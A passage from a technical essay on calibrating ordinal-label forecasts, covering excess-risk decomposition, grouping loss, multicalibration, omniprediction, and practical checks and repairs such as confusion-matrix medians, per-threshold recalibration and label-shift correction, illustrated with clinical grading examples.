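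Recalibration can't help here, because the calibration is already perfect. Resin and colleagues describe an auto-calibrated forecast as ideal relative to the information in the forecast itself. The errors occur because the model discarded information.

### Two parts of the excess risk

The median label's excess risk over the Bayes rule comes partly from miscalibration and partly from discarded information. Comparing both rules with the best rule that uses only the forecast separates the two parts. That rule outputs the median of the true distribution given the forecast.

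miscalibration part = risk of the median label − risk of the best rule that sees only the forecast

information part = risk of the best rule that sees only the forecast − risk of the Bayes rule

The two parts add up to the excess risk, and neither can be negative. The median rule uses only the forecast, so it can't have lower risk than the best rule that uses only the forecast. That rule in turn can't have lower risk than the Bayes rule, which may use the whole input.

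For absolute error, the excess-risk formula gives the size of each part. G_k(f) is the true probability of label k or lower given the forecast, and G_k(x) is the same probability given the whole input.

- Miscalibration costs |2G_k(f) − 1| at each threshold where F_k and G_k(f) are on opposite sides of 1/2.
- Discarded information costs |2G_k(x) − 1| at each threshold where G_k(f) and G_k(x) are on opposite sides of 1/2.

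Summing over the thresholds and averaging over the cases gives the two parts. In the example, G_k(f) is 0.6 at all four thresholds, and G_k(x) is 0 for the cases with label 5. Each of those cases adds 1 at each threshold, so the average over all cases is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

Discarding information therefore makes the label worse only where that information would have moved the median. Suppose we could learn from the inputs only that half of the cases have a 68% chance of label 1 and the other half have a 52% chance, with all remaining probability on label 5. A forecast of 60% for every case would hide this difference, but label 1 would still be the median, and so the best label, for both halves.

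For the thousand retinal images with the same forecast, miscalibration accounts for 0.10 steps of the excess (1.22 − 1.12), and not using information about haemorrhages accounts for 0.27 (1.12 − 0.85). Almost all of the second part (0.25) arises at threshold 2, where the true probability is 0.75 for images without haemorrhages but averages 0.45 over all thousand images.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a split of this kind for every proper loss, meaning every loss for which reporting the true distribution is among the best choices. Absolute error is proper if we score a forecast by the error of its median label, but it is not strictly proper, because many forecasts have the same median label. They also show that, for strictly proper losses such as the ranked probability score, the information part is zero only if the forecast retains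 everything in the input that is relevant to the label. This does not hold for median labels, as the example with 68% and 52% shows.

### How much the discarded information can cost

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues study the two parts for decisions between two labels. Let U be the sum of the losses from a false alarm and from a miss, and let t be the probability at which the two decisions have the same expected loss. For absolute error with two labels, U is 2 and t is 1/2. Let c be the true frequency of the event among cases with forecast p. Miscalibration adds U·|c − t| to the expected loss if p and c lead to different decisions, and nothing otherwise.

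The information part has no such formula in terms of c alone, because it depends on how the true probabilities vary among the cases with forecast p. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use *grouping loss* for the variance v of these probabilities, and prove that its cost lies between two bounds:

lower bound = U·(v − v_0), or 0 if v is smaller than v_0

upper bound = (U/2)·(√(v + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

Here v_0 is (1 − c)(c − t) if c is at least t, and c(t − c) otherwise. A variance up to v_0 could be harmless, but with any more, some of the true probabilities must be on the other side of the cut-off from c.

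The table applies the bounds to a calibrated forecast of 0.6 with U = 2 and t = 1/2.

| True probabilities behind the forecast | Variance | Lower bound | Actual cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 and 0.52, equally often | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 20% of cases, 0.5 in 80% | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, equally often | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 and 0.3, equally often | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
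| 1 in 60% of cases, 0 in 40% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The second and third rows have the same variance but different losses, so no formula based only on the mean and variance could be exact. Even so, both bounds are tight for t = 1/2, meaning that some distribution with the given mean and variance reaches each one. If c equals t, v_0 is zero and any variation adds loss.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate c by sorting the cases into 15 equally large bins by forecast and taking the observed frequency in each bin. Estimating v is harder because nobody observes the true probability for an individual case. Within each bin, they fit a small decision tree that divides the inputs into at most five regions, then use separate data to measure how much the frequency of the event differs between regions. This misses any variation within a region, so it captures only part of the grouping loss.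 They estimate the excess loss it causes as the midpoint between the two bounds.

### Tests on hate-speech classifiers

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the estimates on six language models that others had already trained to detect hate speech. They used 14 datasets and 11 cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.99, and tried nine ways of improving the decisions. Five of these only recalibrate the forecasts. The other four also use the model's internal representation of the text. One refits the model's last layer, two train different kinds of tree-based model on the representation, and one corrects the forecasts region by region.

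Across combinations of model, dataset and cut-off, the estimated loss from miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in the gain from isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing curve to the observed frequencies. Four common measures of calibration error predicted the gain very poorly, because a large error in a probability is harmless if it doesn't change the decision.

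The estimated excess loss due to grouping loss explained about half of the variation in the other four methods' gains over isotonic regression. Calibration errors, the Brier score and a measure of ranking quality each explained at most 10%. For the total gain from refitting the last layer, the sum of the estimated excess losses due to miscalibration and grouping loss explained 83% of the variation, compared with 60% for miscalibration alone. These are strong results for estimates available before any retraining. The evidence is somewhat narrow for so many combinations, though, because all the models perform the same task and some datasets are mergers of others.

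More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression, which was also at least ten times faster. Refitting the last layer and adding tree-based models improved results more, but one of the tree-based methods took about ten million times as long to compute as isotonic regression. On average, the estimated losses were highest for cut-offs near 0.5, the cut-off the median rule uses at every threshold.

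Recalibration is enough when miscalibration causes most of the estimated loss. This tends to happen when the forecast and the true frequency lead to different decisions and the true frequency is far from the cut-off. When the true frequency is close to the cut-off, correcting the forecast helps little, and variation among the cases matters more. If the estimated losses from miscalibration and from this variation are both small but the decisions are still not good enough, Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest collecting more informative inputs.

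### From two labels to an ordinal scale

An ordinal scale with K labels involves K − 1 decisions of this kind, each with U = 2 and t = 1/2. If we group the cases by their full forecast, the bounds hold at every threshold, because the proofs use only the mean and variance of the true probabilities within a group. Summing them over the thresholds gives bounds on the whole information part. In the opening example, both bounds are 0.4 at each of the four thresholds, so each sums to 1.6, which equals the actual loss.

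With real data, few cases share the same full forecast, so it is more practical to treat each threshold as a separate two-label problem and group cases by F_k alone. The losses from miscalibration and discarded information still add up to the correct excess risk, because F_k alone determines which side of threshold k the median label falls on. But the split between them can change. In the earlier example of two forecasts that are threshold calibrated but give the wrong labels, this method attributes no loss to miscalibration, although correcting the full forecasts would reduce the average error by 0.20 steps. It attributes those 0.20 steps to discarded information instead, so a team that relied on the estimate might retrain its model when a better recalibration would have been enough.

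Correcting each threshold separately can also put the cumulative probabilities out of order. The summed bounds may not be tight, because the true cumulative probabilities must be in order and the worst cases at different thresholds may not be able to occur together. Perez-Lebel and colleagues leave problems with more than two classes to future work, so their experiments don't show how accurate the estimates would be for ordinal labels.

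### Subgroups behind a correct average

When a forecast discards information, the resulting errors can fall almost entirely on one group. Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance of label 1 and a 10% chance of label 5 for everyone, and these frequencies are correct. Suppose also that the patients with label 5 are exactly those from one clinic. The forecast is auto-calibrated, and its predicted average error of 0.4 steps is correct. But the median rule gives everyone label 1, which is four steps too low for every patient from that clinic and correct for everyone else.

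Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Among the thousand retinal images, label 3 is one step too low for those with haemorrhages and one step too high for the others. The predicted error of 1.12 steps is the average of 0.94 for the first group and 1.30 for the second. No check that uses only forecasts and labels can reveal this.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) shows that calibration can vary widely between groups. It measures how far a classifier's average probability for its top class exceeds its accuracy among survey respondents grouped by ethnicity and education. The gap was 1.7 percentage points for Asian and other respondents with some college education and 11.6 for Hispanic respondents with at least a college degree. The classifier was overconfident for every group, so one overall figure would show the direction of the error but hide a nearly sevenfold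 difference in its size. The measure concerns only the most probable class, so it doesn't show how many median labels would be wrong.

### More informative forecasts

The most direct remedy is a model that makes better use of the inputs. If two forecasts are auto-calibrated and the first contains all the information in the second, the first gives median labels that are at least as good on average, because the second forecast and its label can be worked out from the first. Even without this relation, the predicted average errors of two auto-calibrated forecasts are correct, so the one with the lower predicted error is the better choice for median labels.

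Finer distinctions also leave fewer cases from which to estimate each probability, so they help only if there is enough data. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with decision trees, which divide the inputs into groups and predict the observed frequencies in each. A tree with a single group had no calibration loss and a grouping loss of 0.15. A larger tree reduced the grouping loss to 0.12 but had a calibration loss of 0.29, so its total loss was higher.

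Estimating the true probabilities accurately for every input may take an enormous amount of data. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, cite a classic result for two labels. If we assume only that the true probability changes smoothly with d input features, the average error of the best estimate can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of training cases. With ten features, halving the error could take about 4,000 times as many cases. Real problems often have structure that makes learning easier, but this worst case explains why researchers look for guarantees weaker than matching the Bayes rule.

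### Calibration within many groups

*Multicalibration* requires the forecasts to be calibrated overall and within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so one patient can be counted among women, people over 70 and patients of a particular clinic. For ordinal labels, the strongest version applies to cases in a group that share the same forecast probability for every label, and it requires each label to occur among them as often as forecast.

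The median label is then the best label for anyone who sees the forecast and knows whether the case belongs to a given group. The predicted average error is also correct within each group. In the clinic example, the model would have to give that clinic's patients a different forecast, because they all have label 5. If the images with haemorrhages are one of the groups, the forecasts must also separate them from the rest of the thousand images. These guarantees don't cover groups outside the collection. For example, a forecast can be calibrated for women and for people over 70 but not for women over 70.

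A weaker version requires only that each issued label be a median of the true labels within each group, so that no group has any swap regret. The Bayes rule always satisfies this for all groups at once. Not every property of a distribution can be predicted correctly for all groups at once. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the variance with an example in which half of the cases always have the outcome 1 and the other half always have the outcome 2. A predicted variance of 0 is right within each half but wrong for all cases together, where the variance is 1/4.

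The number of cases needed depends on how many probabilities must be calibrated jointly. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, for a single probability, a multicalibration error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε³ cases, up to logarithmic factors. Plain calibration, which even a constant forecast can achieve, requires about 1/ε². The number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor to the upper bound, and 1/ε² cases are enough if the collection of groups is small and fixed. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues cite a result that the exponent rises to d + 2 when d averages must be calibrated jointly. A five-label forecast has four cumulative probabilities, so its exponent would be 6. For ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms, these rates give 400 cases for plain calibration, 8,000 for multicalibration at one threshold, and 64 million for multicalibration of the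 full forecast.

Multicalibrating each threshold separately is much less demanding, but it has the same weakness as threshold calibration and can leave swap regret. These results also weight the error in each group by the group's share of all cases, so with a total error of 0.05, the forecasts for a group that makes up 5% of the cases could be completely wrong.

Calibrating only the medians within groups may need less data, but the known rates for quantiles don't show whether it does, because they rely on the outcome having a bounded density. Under that assumption, no single value can have positive probability, but every ordinal label that occurs does. Hu and colleagues avoid such an assumption for calibration without groups. Their method makes randomized predictions one case at a time, and its total swap regret over T cases is at most of order √T·log T, so the average per case shrinks towards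 zero. However, its predictions can be any number between 0 and 1, so they would still have to be converted to labels.

The region-by-region correction in the hate-speech experiments is a simple form of this approach. It replaces each forecast with the observed frequency among cases in the same bin and the same region of the inputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, with exact frequencies, the corrected forecast is calibrated, its grouping loss is no higher than before, and the resulting decisions are at least as good. In their experiments, the correction took much less computation than adding tree-based models but gained less.

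### Competing with a class of rules

*Omniprediction* aims to train one forecast that works well for many losses. Each user uses the forecast to pick the label with the lowest expected loss under their own loss table. For every loss in a chosen set, the labels picked this way must do at least as well as the best rule in a chosen class, up to a small error ε.

*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a retailer who forecasts demand before knowing the wholesale price. If the retail price is $1 and the wholesale price is c, the best amount to stock is the 1 − c quantile of demand. The retailer needs a different quantile whenever the wholesale price changes, but would rather not train a new model each time. A clinic has the same problem if it changes its view of how bad grading too low is compared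 with grading too high.

The guarantee for median labels is that no rule in the class has an average absolute error more than ε below theirs. The strength of this guarantee depends on the class. In the opening example, the constant forecast passes if the class contains only rules that give everyone the same label, but fails if the class includes the rule that computes the label from the inputs.

For ordinal labels and absolute error, threshold calibration and a form of *multiaccuracy* are together sufficient. Multiaccuracy requires average forecasts to be right on sets of cases defined by the inputs, and here those sets come from the competing rules. For every rule r and threshold k, the average F_k must equal the share of cases whose true label is k or lower, both among the cases that r labels k or lower and among those that it labels higher.

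The proof compares predicted and actual losses. A rule r that labels a case k or lower is wrong at threshold k if the true label is higher than k. The second condition makes the predicted frequencies of this error and the opposite one correct, so the predicted average loss of r equals its actual average loss. Threshold calibration makes these two losses equal for the median label too. Since the median label has the lowest predicted loss of all rules, its actual loss is no higher than that of any rule in the class.

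The same argument works for any fixed ratio of upward to downward penalties, with the corresponding quantile in place of the median. It also shows that threshold calibration is still useful when combined with the right checks on the inputs, even though it fails to prevent swap regret. For two labels, Gibbs and Tibshirani cite a general version, in which the excess loss over the best rule in the class is at most the multiaccuracy error plus the calibration error.

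Omniprediction can need much less data than multicalibration. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), the first omnipredictors covered all convex losses, including absolute error, but relied on multicalibration and needed a lot of data. For two labels, Gibbs and Tibshirani give a method whose error shrinks roughly as √(V/n), where V measures how rich the class of rules is, which is the same rate as for learning one rule for one loss. They also prove that methods that first achieve calibration and multiaccuracy can't improve on n^(−2/5) in the worst case. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000·V cases at the first rate and at least 100,000 at the second.

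Gibbs and Tibshirani say their method extends to a single quantile, such as the median, but describe predicting several quantities at once as an open direction. Gopalan and colleagues have a method that does this, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of quantities, which would be four for a five-label scale. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) covers forecasts for any number of classes, and *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) explains why the probabilities in such forecasts may have to depend jointly on all of a model's scores.

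Omniprediction limits only the average loss over all cases, so it protects small groups less than large ones. Suppose the class contains a rule that gives label 5 to patients from the clinic in the earlier example and label 1 to everyone else. With ε = 0.04, the median labels could still be four steps too low for one in ten of that clinic's patients.

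## How to test and repair the probabilities

A clinic can test a model on labelled cases that were not used to train it. Yang and Bi (2025), in *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, divide labelled data into three parts: one for training the classifier, one for correcting its probabilities and one for the final evaluation. The last two parts should resemble the patients the clinic will use the model on. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, and someone who needs only the model's predicted labels may need only that first check.

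### Check the issued labels

A confusion matrix counts the cases for each pair of issued and true labels. If each column stands for an issued label, it contains the true labels of all the cases that received that label. Median calibration requires every issued label to be a median of its column, so we can check it by finding the column medians. Resin and colleagues point out that a confusion matrix is also enough to check modal calibration, whereas class-wise conditions require a separate diagram for each class.

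Suppose a model issues label 3 to 200 cases, and their true labels are as follows:

| True label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 34 | 82 | 50 | 24 | 10 |

The true label is below 3 in 116 of the 200 cases, or 58%. The standard error of this share is √(0.58 × 0.42/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 65%. The whole interval is above 50%, so a lower label would probably do better. The running count of true labels, starting from the lowest, reaches 100 (half the cases) at label 2. Changing these 3s to 2s would reduce their average error from 0.97 to 0.81 steps.

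The saving of 0.16 is 2 × 0.58 − 1. In general, if the share of true labels on one side of the issued label exceeds one half by d, moving one step in that direction saves 2d steps per case. A small sample can miss a large saving, because with n cases the interval extends about 0.98/√n on either side of the observed share. For 200 cases that is 7 percentage points, which corresponds to a saving of 0.14 steps per case. For 20 cases it is 22 points, or 0.44 steps.

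A five-label scale allows eight such comparisons, because no true label can be below 1 or above 5. One of them may exclude 50% by chance, so a comparison that only narrowly excludes it should be checked on a second sample. The estimate of swap regret is the sum of the savings in each column, weighted by that column's share of all cases. This estimate is too high on average if the same cases are used to choose the replacements and to measure the savings, so it is better to choose the replacements on one half of the data and measure the savings on the other.

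This check misses errors that cancel within a column, as in the earlier example of six forecasts that all lead to label 2. It also gives no information about whether the probabilities are right.

### Draw a reliability diagram for each threshold

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its forecast probability. For ordinal labels, the natural events are "label k or lower" for each k, which gives four diagrams on a five-label scale. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) includes code that draws all four curves in one plot, counting from the top of the scale. To estimate the observed frequencies, one can group cases with similar forecasts into bins or fit a smooth curve. Resin and colleagues recommend fitting a non-decreasing curve, which is more stable and needs no choice of bins.

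For median labels, each curve matters most near 1/2. If the forecast is 0.90 and the observed frequency is 0.75, the answer at that threshold is still "yes". But suppose 300 cases have an F_2 between 0.50 and 0.60, and 129 of them (43%) have label 2 or lower. The 95% confidence interval, about 37% to 49%, lies below 50%, so "no" would be the better answer for this group and would reduce wrong answers by 14 per 100 cases.

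These diagrams test threshold calibration, which can hold even when the issued labels are wrong. In the earlier two-forecast example, drawing the diagram for threshold 1 separately for each issued label would expose the problem. The forecast is always 0.40, but the observed frequency is 0.70 among cases issued label 2 and 0.10 among those issued label 3. This check requires enough cases with forecasts near 1/2 under each label.

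### Compare the predicted and the actual error

The predicted error of the median label is the sum over the thresholds of the smaller of F_k and 1 − F_k. The test subtracts this from the actual number of steps between the issued and true labels in each case, then averages the differences. For example, 1,000 cases might have a predicted average of 0.62 steps, an actual average of 0.71, and differences with a standard deviation of 0.9. The average difference of 0.09 then has a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.15, so the model is overconfident about its grades.

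This comparison is worth repeating for each issued label, because an overall match can hide opposite errors, as in the two-forecast example. But a mismatch doesn't prove that any label is wrong.

### Split the ranked probability score

As shown earlier, the expected ranked probability score is the sum of (F_k − G_k)² over the thresholds plus the sum of G_k(1 − G_k). When G_k is conditional on the forecast, the first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures the uncertainty that would remain after perfect recalibration.

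*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that, for any proper loss, the first part equals the most that recalibrating the forecasts could reduce the expected loss. One can estimate this reduction by dividing the cases into, say, five groups. For each group, one fits a recalibration method on the other four, applies it to the group left out, and records how much the average score falls. The estimate is the average of the five results.

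The estimate is too low on average if the recalibration method is imperfect, so it gives a lower bound on the true error. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting. Their method adjusts the temperature, then adds small decision trees to correct the remaining errors. In tests on data with known calibration errors, it was the most accurate of five estimators for more than two classes.

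Suppose the five labels make up 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the cases. Forecasting these shares for every case gives an average score of 0.635. If the model scores 0.52, and recalibration lowers this to 0.49, miscalibration accounts for at least about 0.03 of the original score. The recalibrated model's improvement of 0.145 over the constant forecast comes from its ability to distinguish cases, and is worth reporting alongside the miscalibration.

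The split cannot separate information that the model discarded from uncertainty that no model could remove. It also gives weight to errors far from 1/2, which don't affect the labels. Running the same procedure with the absolute error of the median label instead of the score gives a more direct measure. The reduction in error on the parts left out then estimates the miscalibration part of the excess risk, though this estimate is again too low on average.

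When most cases have the same true label, the average score mainly reflects performance on that label. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) therefore introduces a balanced version of the score for predicting the difficulty of exam questions. Like class-balanced absolute error, the balanced score measures something different from the ordinary one, so it isn't a substitute if every patient counts equally.

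### Why expected calibration error is a poor guide

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the most common summary of calibration. It sorts the cases into bins by forecast probability and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Yang and Bi illustrate it with 100 patients and a model that predicts cancer:

| Mean forecast | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
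|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 45 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Actual cancer rate | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The ECE is 0.0675, but only 0.015 of it comes from the third bin, the only one where the forecast and the actual rate are on opposite sides of 1/2. If all ten patients in that bin have a forecast of 0.45, changing their answer from "no" to "yes" reduces the average error by 0.2 steps in the bin and 0.02 steps across all patients. Correcting the other bins wouldn't change any answer.

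With more than two labels, most reports apply ECE only to the probability of the most probable label. This check is even less relevant to the median. In the satisfaction forecast, it would use the 0.35 assigned to label 1, although the median label is 4.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins and can reward false probabilities, as noted earlier, and Berta and colleagues add that the usual estimate tends to be too high. A measure is truthful if it never rewards false probabilities. Lu and colleagues prove that a truthful two-label measure stays truthful when averaged over all classes, but may not when applied only to the top class. Their measure uses bins of equal size, adds up the differences between forecast and outcome in each bin, and squares the totals. The proof relies only on the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the measure also stays truthful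 when summed over the K − 1 thresholds.

### Calibration measures based on decisions

Recent work measures miscalibration by the harm it can do to decisions. The *calibration decision loss* is the most that anyone with a bounded loss could reduce that loss by replacing the forecasts with other values before acting on them. Bairaktari and colleagues show why nobody can estimate it reliably from a sample. Suppose forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration decision loss is zero. The forecasts in a sample will all be different, so someone could replace each one with the outcome that followed it. This would appear to reduce the average squared error by at least 1/9, however large the sample.

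*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with the *cutoff calibration error*. An interval's error is the sum of outcome minus forecast over the cases whose forecasts fall in that interval, divided by the total number of cases, ignoring the sign. The cutoff calibration error is the largest such error over all intervals. If it is small, moving a decision-maker's cutoff can't reduce their loss much. The sample estimate is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and 10,000 cases, this margin is about 0.22, which is too wide to be useful. The estimate is probably much closer to the true value than that, because the bound must hold for every possible distribution.

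*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* studies which sets of corrections allow a reliable estimate. This depends on how many different ways the corrections in a set can divide the forecasts into "yes" and "no". The set of corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts allows a reliable estimate, but the set of all smooth corrections does not.

Bairaktari and colleagues object that order-preserving corrections account for forecasts that are generally too high or too low, but not for general over- or underconfidence. They instead change how people use the forecasts. In a simple version, users round each forecast to a coarser value before deciding, so that each value covers many cases. Their new measure bounds the swap regret of decisions made in a similar way, and it can be estimated with close to the smallest possible error.

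The median rule is a much easier case, because absolute error uses only the cutoff 1/2 at each threshold. Overconfidence that leaves every F_k on the correct side of 1/2 doesn't affect it, so the objection is less important here. One can test a threshold by counting how many answers would be wrong with cutoffs of 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and so on, and comparing these counts with the count for 1/2. One can also estimate the swap regret of the issued labels, because there are only 3,125 ways to replace five labels, whereas a continuous forecast allows infinitely many. The confusion matrix is therefore already a decision-based calibration test for this use. A clinic that might later change its loss has more reason to use the broader measures.

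### Ways to repair the forecasts

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reviews methods that correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. Each learns a correction from the calibration cases, and the test cases then show whether it helped. The case counts below are only a rough guide.

| Repair | What to fit on a five-label scale | Cases needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace labels by column medians | 5 replacement labels | about 200 per issued label | leaves the probabilities unchanged |
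| Temperature scaling | 1 number | a few hundred | cannot correct most errors in a particular direction |
| Logistic curve per threshold | 8 numbers | several hundred, with many on each side of every threshold | fixed shape of curve |
| Isotonic curve per threshold | 4 step-shaped curves | thousands | follows chance patterns in small samples |
| Matrix scaling | 30 numbers | thousands, or a suitable penalty | overfits easily |

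**Replacing issued labels.** This repair replaces each issued label with the median of the true labels in the calibration cases that received it. If labels 2 and 3 both become 2, the merged group still has median 2, so one round is enough when the medians are known exactly. With real data, it makes sense to change a label only when the interval for the relevant share excludes 50%. A replacement that reverses the order of two labels, such as turning 2 into 4 and 3 into 2, is also suspect.

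Temperature scaling uses the temperature that gives the best logarithmic or ranked probability score on the calibration cases. A new temperature can change the median label, so the column medians need checking again afterwards. A single temperature is unlikely to fix a model that consistently grades one step too low.

**Recalibrating each cumulative probability.** For each threshold, mark every calibration case 1 if its true label is k or lower and 0 otherwise. The logistic method, also known as Platt scaling, fits two numbers A and B in

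log(new F_k/(1 − new F_k)) = A·log(F_k/(1 − F_k)) + B

If A is positive, the new F_k is at least 1/2 whenever the old one is at least 1/(1 + e^(B/A)). With A = 0.8 and B = −0.3, for example, this cutoff is about 0.59. For the median label, the repair therefore only replaces the cutoff of 1/2 with another one. Any correction that preserves the order of the F_k at a threshold does the same, apart from possible ties.

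Fitting these cutoffs through the label probabilities may work better than choosing them to minimise the average absolute error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares similar methods for models that score answers from AI systems. It uses cut-points to turn the difference between two scores into an ordered rating of how much better one answer is. Fitting the cut-points through the rating probabilities consistently worked better than tuning them on absolute error. A likely reason is that absolute error changes only when a case crosses a cut-point, while the probabilities use information from all the cases.

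*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the curve never decreases. It sorts the cases by F_k and averages outcomes wherever a higher one comes before a lower one, repeating until the values never decrease. The outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression's cutoff calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any distribution. They also give an example with four forecast values in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no logistic curve fits the outcome frequencies at all four values.

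In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, and ranked them by the Brier score on test cases. Smooth logistic methods did best overall for two labels. Isotonic regression did worse than a version that joins its steps with straight lines, and methods based on bins often made the forecasts worse, even when they reduced ECE. These findings don't contradict the proof, which covers unusual distributions and large samples. For most clinics, a logistic curve is a sensible first choice, with isotonic regression as an alternative if there are thousands of cases and the logistic curve clearly doesn't fit.

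Matrix scaling recalibrates all the probabilities together, so the new probability of each label can depend on the old probabilities of all labels. It can correct some errors that separate threshold curves cannot. In *CalArena*, ordinary matrix scaling overfitted and barely improved on temperature scaling, although it fits many more parameters. The version that ranked first on average used penalties suited to the numbers of cases and classes. With only three classes, however, it lost more often than it won against a good method that corrects each class separately. These comparisons used the Brier score, which ignores the order of the labels, so they offer only indirect evidence about median labels.

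The amount of data needed for full recalibration depends on how one combines the errors. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, group similar forecasts into bins and weight the error in each bin by its share of the cases. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε² cases, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the largest weighted error below ε. The bound rises to 4/ε⁴ for the square root of the sum of the squared weighted errors. For ε = 0.05, these bounds are 400 and 640,000 cases, ignoring logarithms and other constants. They have no such guarantee for the plain sum of the weighted errors, which is the version closest to ECE.

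Yang and Bi propose a different repair that deliberately raises forecasts when underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. In their cancer example, weighting underestimates five times as heavily as overestimates raises the calibration cost from 0.0675 to 0.1275. Raised forecasts may suit someone who reads the probability itself. A clinic that uses the forecasts to choose labels should instead keep the probabilities accurate and change the cutoff, because doing both would count the extra harm of underestimating twice.

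A clinic should compare the average absolute error of the labels on the test cases before and after any repair. In the *CalArena* experiments on two-label tables with older types of model, the best repairs beat only about 60% of the alternatives, while leaving the forecasts alone beat about half. If a threshold repair improves the diagrams but the column medians are still wrong, the clinic can replace the issued labels as a final step.

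### When the recalibrated curves cross

Correcting the thresholds separately can put the cumulative probabilities out of order. Predicting each category with a separate model causes a similar problem. In *Comparing methods for risk prediction of multicategory outcomes*, separate logistic models for death, survival with impairment and survival without it gave some patients probabilities that did not add up to 100%.

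If the curves cross, the version of the median rule to use is the counting one, which predicts the label 1 plus the number of thresholds with F_k below 1/2. This gives the same label as sorting the F_k in increasing order and then applying the median rule.

With the count, the issued label can't be further from the true label than the number of wrong answers. This is because the true label is also 1 plus a count, the number of thresholds below it, and each wrong answer changes the count by one. Stopping at the first F_k of at least 1/2 has no such guarantee. Suppose the recalibrated values are 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and the true label is 5. Only the answer at threshold 1 is wrong. The count gives label 4, one step away, but stopping at the first value of at least 1/2 gives label 1, four steps away.

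Sorting the estimated cumulative probabilities also never increases the sum of their squared errors, because the true cumulative probabilities are in order. Someone who needs a predicted loss as well as a label should therefore use the sorted values.

Another option is to keep the F_k from crossing by using the same increasing correction at every threshold, though this may fit less well. *A Neural Approach to Ordinal Regression* (2020) assesses dyslexia risk with a network whose threshold outputs share all their weights and differ only in a constant. A logistic repair can similarly use one positive A for all thresholds and values of B that never decrease along the scale.

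### When the mix of labels changes

A model can pass every check at one hospital and fail at another because the second has more severe cases. If images of each grade look the same at both hospitals and only the shares of the grades differ, there is a simple correction. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of label y given a forecast is proportional to the share of label y multiplied by how often cases with that label receive the forecast. Only the share has changed, so

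new p_y is proportional to p_y × (new share of y)/(old share of y)

Here is the correction for one patient who moves from a screening clinic to a referral hospital:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Share at the clinic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Share at the hospital | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Forecast × ratio of shares | 0.184 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
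| Corrected forecast | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 1.024, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. The median label rises from 2 to 3. If the original forecast is auto-calibrated at the clinic, the corrected one gives the right probabilities at the hospital. Label 3 then has an expected error of 1.08 steps at the hospital, compared with 1.25 for label 2.

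The new shares can come from a random sample of local cases that specialists have graded. Counting the model's median labels usually gives shares that differ from the true ones, but one can correct for this if the model's error rates are known. Suppose a model flags 80% of severe cases and 10% of the others, and it flags 31% of patients at the new hospital. If s is the share of severe cases, then 0.80s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.31, so s is 30%. With five labels, the same method uses the full confusion matrix and five equations, but the answer becomes unstable if the model often confuses neighbouring grades.

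The correction can fail if the new hospital uses a different camera, or if its "moderate" cases tend to be closer to "severe". Comparing the forecasts for cases with the same true grade at both hospitals tests the assumption behind the correction, since their distributions should be similar. If the new hospital already has several hundred graded cases, recalibrating on them directly is safer. Column medians also depend on the mix of labels, so a table of replacement labels from one hospital needs checking before it is used at another.

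### When the target has a different definition

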